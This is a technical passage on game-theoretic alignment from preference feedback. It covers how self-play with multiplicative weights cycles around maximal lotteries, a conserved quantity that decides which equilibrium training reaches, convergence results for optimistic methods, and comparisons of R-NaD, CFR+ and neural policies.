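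Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to disagree with the weights it chooses. When they applied the method to 20 agents and 54 Atari games, they used an equilibrium from a linear-program solver. They suggested but did not use an algorithm that should find the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

A developer could combine the two rules by grouping responses that say the same thing, giving each group an equal share of the reference probability, and dividing each share within the group in proportion to the pretrained model's probabilities. If the responses in each group are exact duplicates, the equilibrium in the limit has maximum entropy across the groups and keeps the pretrained model's proportions within them. Adding another wording to a group wouldn't change the group's total probability. The developer would still have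 to decide which responses say the same thing, and two answers that differ only in a caveat could count as one group or two.

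## Which equilibrium training reaches without a fixed penalty

A fixed penalty usually keeps the trained policy some distance from every maximal lottery. Some training methods avoid this by dropping the penalty or by moving the reference along with the policy. If there are several maximal lotteries, the update rule and the starting point determine which one the policy reaches, if any.

### Self-play with multiplicative weights

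Suppose a policy π plays against a copy of itself, and let m(y) be the expected margin of response y against π. The multiplicative-weights method replaces π(y) with

π(y) · exp(η m(y)) / Z,

where η is the step size and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Responses that beat the current policy become more likely, and responses that lose to it become less likely.

In the five-voter election, if all three options start with equal probability, *b* gains first because it beats *c* by 3. As *b* becomes common, *a* gains because it beats *b*. Then *c* gains at *a*'s expense, *b* gains again, and the cycle repeats. The policy never settles at the maximal lottery (3/5, 1/5, 1/5).

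To see why, let p be a maximal lottery. One step changes KL(p, π) by

−η pᵀMπ + log Z.

The first term is never positive because p is maximal. The second term is never negative because the policy's expected margin against itself is 0 and the exponential function is convex. If p gives every option positive probability, then pᵀM = 0, so the first term is 0 and each step leaves the policy at least as far from p as before.

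As η shrinks, log Z shrinks faster than η, so the divergence stays constant in the limit of very small steps. For the five voters, this means π(*a*)³ · π(*b*) · π(*c*) never changes. From a uniform start, *a*'s probability swings between 33% and about 83% forever. With larger steps, the cycles widen and the policy drifts towards the boundary, where some probabilities are close to 0.

Many learning methods, including multiplicative weights with suitable step sizes, make the average of all the policies hard to beat. A response y's expected margin against this average policy is the average of its margins m(y) during training. Since the policy always earns 0 against itself, this is also the average regret for not having always played y. These methods guarantee that average regret approaches 0, so no response can beat the average policy by much. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence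 in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding identity for a wider class of zero-sum games.

The average policy is awkward to deploy when the policies are language models. A developer could save the model after every training step and pick a saved copy at random for each response, but Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, object to the storage and computation this requires. Averaging the models' parameters takes less of both but doesn't average the probabilities they assign to responses. Researchers have therefore looked for methods whose last policy converges, and *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that such methods exist for NLHF.

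### Which options die out

Even when the policy cycles, its probability on options outside the essential set approaches 0. Some maximal lottery p gives positive probability to every option in the essential set and strictly beats every option outside it. Then pᵀMπ is at least a positive constant times the probability π gives to outside options. With very small steps, KL(p, π) falls at least that fast. It can't fall below 0, so the outside options' probability approaches 0. The probability of an option in the essential set never approaches 0, because KL(p, π) would then become infinite.

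In the six-option tournament with five options on a circle, the sixth option's probability rises whenever options 1 and 3 are common. But the sixth option loses to the equilibrium by 1/5 on average, so in the long run its probability shrinks by a factor of about e every five units of time, where one unit is 1/η steps. Self-play therefore eliminates the sixth option, even though it is in the top cycle, the uncovered set and the minimal covering set.

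Multiplicative weights with very small steps becomes the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the shares of competing species change. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* compares several such models. In one, pairs of individuals meet and the stronger species replaces the weaker. Simulations with 25,000 individuals oscillate around the equilibrium. In a finite population, however, chance eventually eliminates all species except one.

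Brandl and Brandt's own process in that paper uses an urn of balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a random voter draws two balls and relabels the less preferred one to match the other. With probability r, a random ball instead gets a random label, which the paper calls a mutation. If r is small and the urn is large enough, the urn's composition is close to a maximal lottery in almost every round. Mutations bring back lost options and damp the cycles. But if they are too rare for the size of the urn, all the balls have the same label most of the time.

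The process can work quickly when there is a Condorcet winner. In a simulation with 50 balls and 900 voters, at least 45 balls had the Condorcet winner's label in all but three rounds from round 177 on. By round 177, only 160 voters had made any comparisons.

Laslier and Laslier studied an urn that grows. If each round adds a ball for the winner of a random pair, options outside the bipartisan set vanish, but the rest can cycle forever. If each round instead draws three balls, compares two of them and then compares the winner with the third, the urn converges to the equilibrium of the tournament game.

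### A quantity that training cannot change

When there are several maximal lotteries and at least one of them gives every option a positive probability, we can predict which one the last policy will reach, if it converges.

Assume that the policy is tabular, meaning that it has a separate adjustable probability for each response. Let p and q be two maximal lotteries, and let d = p − q. Since some maximal lottery uses every option, pᵀM = qᵀM = 0, so dᵀM = 0. A multiplicative update adds ηMπ to the logarithms of the probabilities, plus the same constant for every response. The entries of d sum to 0, so the constant cancels, and

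Σ d(y) log π(y)

is the same after the update as before. This holds for steps of any size, and also if the update uses the margins against some other policy instead of π.

Suppose the policies start at π₀ and converge to a maximal lottery π* that uses every option. The quantity must have the same value at both, so

Σ d(y) log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) = 0

for every such d. This is the condition for π* to minimise KL(p, π₀) over all maximal lotteries p. *The limit is therefore the KL projection of the starting policy.* Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that each update changes the KL divergence from every equilibrium by the same amount, so the closest equilibrium always stays the closest.

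The starting policy thus plays the same role as the reference policy does when the penalty goes to zero. In the four-option example with no tied pair, a method that starts from the uniform policy and converges must end at the maximum-entropy lottery, (0.377, 0.245, 0.170, 0.208).

The urn process selects a slightly different lottery. In its continuous version, the expected margin of option i against the resting composition p is proportional to 1 − 1/(n p(i)), where n is the number of options. The average of these margins over any maximal lottery q is zero, so the sum of q(i)/p(i) over all options is n. As mutations become rarer, p therefore approaches the maximal lottery with the largest product of probabilities. In the four-option example, that lottery is (0.383, 0.235, 0.177, 0.206), whatever the urn contained at the start.

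### Where the rule fails

The derivation requires a maximal lottery that gives every option positive probability. Otherwise, dᵀM can be non-zero for options outside the essential set, and those options can influence the result before their probabilities become negligible.

In the five-voter election where *a* and *c* tie, the maximal lotteries give *a* at least 3/4 and *c* the rest. While *b* still has some probability, *a*'s probability grows because *a* beats *b*, and *c*'s shrinks three times as fast in proportional terms. With very small steps, π(*a*)³ · π(*c*) stays constant. Starting from a uniform policy, this product is 1/81, so *a*'s probability approaches 98.7% as *b*'s approaches zero. The KL projection of the uniform policy onto the maximal lotteries gives *a* 75%. A penalty that shrinks to zero would therefore leave *c* with a quarter of the probability, while self-play without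 a penalty leaves it with about 1%.

Averaging the policies can also break the rule. Every policy along a cycle has the same value of Σ d(y) log π(y), but their average generally has a different value because the logarithm is nonlinear. Averaging changes which equilibrium is selected only if the policies don't converge, since otherwise their average approaches the same limit.

The rule also doesn't cover every method that trains a table of probabilities. An ordinary policy-gradient step multiplies each response's update by its current probability, so the sum is no longer constant.

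### When the last policy converges

Plain multiplicative weights usually doesn't converge to a mixed equilibrium, but a small change fixes this. The optimistic version counts the most recent margins twice, using the extra copy as a prediction of the next ones, and subtracts that copy a step later. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) shows how this damps the cycles when the equilibrium is unique and uses every option. Each step reduces the KL divergence from the equilibrium by an amount proportional to η² times the variance of the options' payoffs under the current policy.

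Until recently, the proofs of convergence assumed a unique equilibrium. Under that assumption, Wei and colleagues proved in 2020 that the last policy eventually converges at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Chen and colleagues instead assumed that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, and proved linear convergence to the KL projection of the starting policy. Their bound on the time before this rate begins grows polynomially as the smallest equilibrium probability shrinks, while the earlier bound grows exponentially.

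*Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) proves without either assumption that the last policy converges to an equilibrium if the step size is small enough and every option starts with positive probability. This was hard to prove because the method slows down near the boundary even if it isn't near an equilibrium. Orabona showed that the limit must be an equilibrium by proving that no option whose probability vanishes could beat it. The proof also bounds the KL divergence from every equilibrium, so the limit must give positive probability to every option in the essential set.

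| Maximal lotteries | Convergence of the last policy | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| one | eventually linear | that lottery |
| several, at least one using every option | eventually linear | KL projection of the starting policy |
| several, none using every option | proved, but with no rate | depends on the path |

### How often an equilibrium uses every response

For generic margins, a preference matrix has exactly one equilibrium, which usually gives many responses zero probability. This contradicts Chen and colleagues, who call their assumption natural and say that preference matrices typically have infinitely many equilibria.

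When the number of responses n is even, an equilibrium that uses all of them is never the only one, so the probability that a random game has such an equilibrium is 0. When n is odd, the probability is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ by Brandl's formula, or about one in a million for 21 responses.

The assumption is more realistic for some learned preference models. If each response is a point in a plane and the payoff between two responses is their cross product, some equilibrium uses every response whenever the points surround the origin. Ten points in independent, uniformly random directions do so with a probability of about 98%. But if people mostly agree on quality, there is usually a Condorcet winner, and the assumption fails again.

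Chen and colleagues mostly tested matrices built to have several equilibria. With 10 responses and a tabular policy, the optimistic method converged linearly on every matrix, while methods with a fixed penalty stopped improving at a level set by the penalty. These tests confirm the theorem but don't measure how often real preference data meet its assumption.

### Arbitrarily slow convergence

We can infer little about a training run of fixed length from a guarantee of eventual convergence. Cai and colleagues cite their 2024 proof that, for any number of steps T, there is a zero-sum game with two options per player in which the last policies of the optimistic method are still far from equilibrium after T steps. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that stopping at the best moment doesn't always help, because in some of these games every pair of policies up to step T has a total variation distance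 of at least 1/3 from the equilibrium.

This doesn't contradict the convergence theorems, because the game depends on T. Training eventually converges on every game, but no fixed number of steps is enough for all games. The slow cases have an equilibrium close to a corner, where almost all the probability is on one option. The policies then spend a long time near the boundary, where payoffs have very little variance and each step makes almost no progress.

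The players in these examples have different roles, but the problem also occurs in symmetric games. Suppose two players play the game once in each role, so that each option is a pair (i, j), meaning "play i in the first role and j in the second". With two choices per role, this gives a symmetric game with four options. If self-play starts from the uniform policy, the two parts of the pair stay independent, and each follows the same path as in the original game.

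Policies far from equilibrium can still be hard to exploit. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove this bound for games with two options per player and an equilibrium that uses both: if training starts from uniform policies, then in at least one of the first T steps, the players could gain a total of at most about √(log T/T) by switching to best responses.

The average policy has a stronger guarantee. Under the optimistic method, no response can gain more than a constant times (log n)/T against it, in every game with n options. Cai and colleagues also show how to turn one method's averages into another method's last policies, with the same guarantee. The optimistic method's policies converge, so their average approaches the same equilibrium. A developer can therefore use the average for its more reliable speed without changing which equilibrium training selects.

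### Different solvers, different equilibria

In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal compared standard solvers on six games whose equilibria are known exactly. One was regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the method used to train DeepNash, an AI system that plays the board game Stratego. R-NaD penalises departures from a reference policy but periodically resets the reference to the current policy. Another was CFR+, developed for poker, which tracks how much better each action would have done and outputs a weighted average of its policies.

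In one game, the first player's equilibrium strategies are (p, 2p, 1 − 3p), with p between 0 and 1/3. The third action is "safe", meaning it always yields the value of the game. All solvers started from the uniform policy.

| Method | Policy used | p |
|---|---|---|
| R-NaD | last | 0.218 |
| CFR+ | average | 0.275 |
| Multiplicative weights | average | 0.334 |
| Multiplicative weights | last | no convergence |

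We can predict the first result from the conserved quantity. Some equilibrium uses every action of both players, so the derivation works for each player separately. Here d is proportional to (1, 2, −3), and the conserved quantity is 0 at the uniform policy. This gives 4p³ = (1 − 3p)³, so p = 1/(3 + ∛4) ≈ 0.218, which is also the value of p at the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

R-NaD's penalty doesn't change this prediction. Each step moves the quantity a fixed fraction of the way towards its value at the reference. A policy that starts with the reference's value therefore keeps it, even when the reference is reset, while a policy that starts with a different value soon takes on the reference's. This is consistent with Leal's steering experiments, in which the starting policy made little difference. Leal conjectures that R-NaD selects the KL projection of its initial reference. The derivation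 proves this for single-move games in which some equilibrium uses every action, provided the policies start with the same value as the reference and converge to such an equilibrium.

The quantity also suggests why averaging multiplicative weights gives such a different answer. Throughout training, the three probabilities are in the ratio x : y : x^(1/3)y^(2/3), where x and y are the weights of the first two actions and the third term is the safe action. The safe action has a probability of 35% at equilibrium, but only 4% when the first action is 99 times as likely as the second, and 18% when the second is 99 times as likely as the first. An average over wide swings therefore gives the safe action too little probability, and in the table it gets almost none. Leal ruled out one common explanation for this drift, the way CFR replaces negative regrets with zero, and left the cause open. CFR+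 doesn't use multiplicative updates, so its drift may have a different cause.

To check that the pattern wasn't specific to these games, Leal generated 180 more by adding one to three safe actions to random games with two actions per player. R-NaD and CFR+ both converged in 162 of them. R-NaD reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium in all 162, with an error of at most 0.0006, while CFR+ ended at lower entropy in 94%. In the game from the table, increasing the number of iterations from 2,000 to 200,000 moved CFR+ from 0.272 to 0.283, further from maximum entropy.

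All 180 games have an equilibrium that uses every action, so they test the rule only where the derivation already applies. R-NaD also needed a step size adjusted to each game's payoffs. With a fixed step size, it failed to converge on about half of the games.

The derivation doesn't cover Kuhn poker because its players act in sequence. In that game, R-NaD bluffed with the lowest card 18.0% of the time and CFR+ 6.8%, compared with 20.1% in the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

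### Neural networks

A neural network uses the same parameters for many responses, so a step that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of similar responses. As a result, Σ d(y) log π(y) can drift during training even if every payoff is exact. Two networks with the same starting probabilities could then reach different equilibria.

Leal measured this effect in the steering experiments on Kuhn poker by comparing a table of probabilities with small neural networks, with 30 random seeds for each. A simple network with 770 parameters matched the table to within 0.03 at all nine target equilibria. A network with an attention mechanism, the main component of modern language models, differed from the table by up to 0.043 near the ends of the range. Leal then gave the two networks nearly equal numbers of parameters and the same learning rate, and any systematic difference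 between them was at most 0.018. The attention network's results still varied 1.6 times as much between seeds as the simple network's.

These tests favoured the networks, because at each step Leal calculated the exact update for a table and trained the network to copy it. Chen and colleagues trained neural policies on games with 100 responses, and the optimistic method still did better than its competitors. They lacked the computing resources to test it on a language model.
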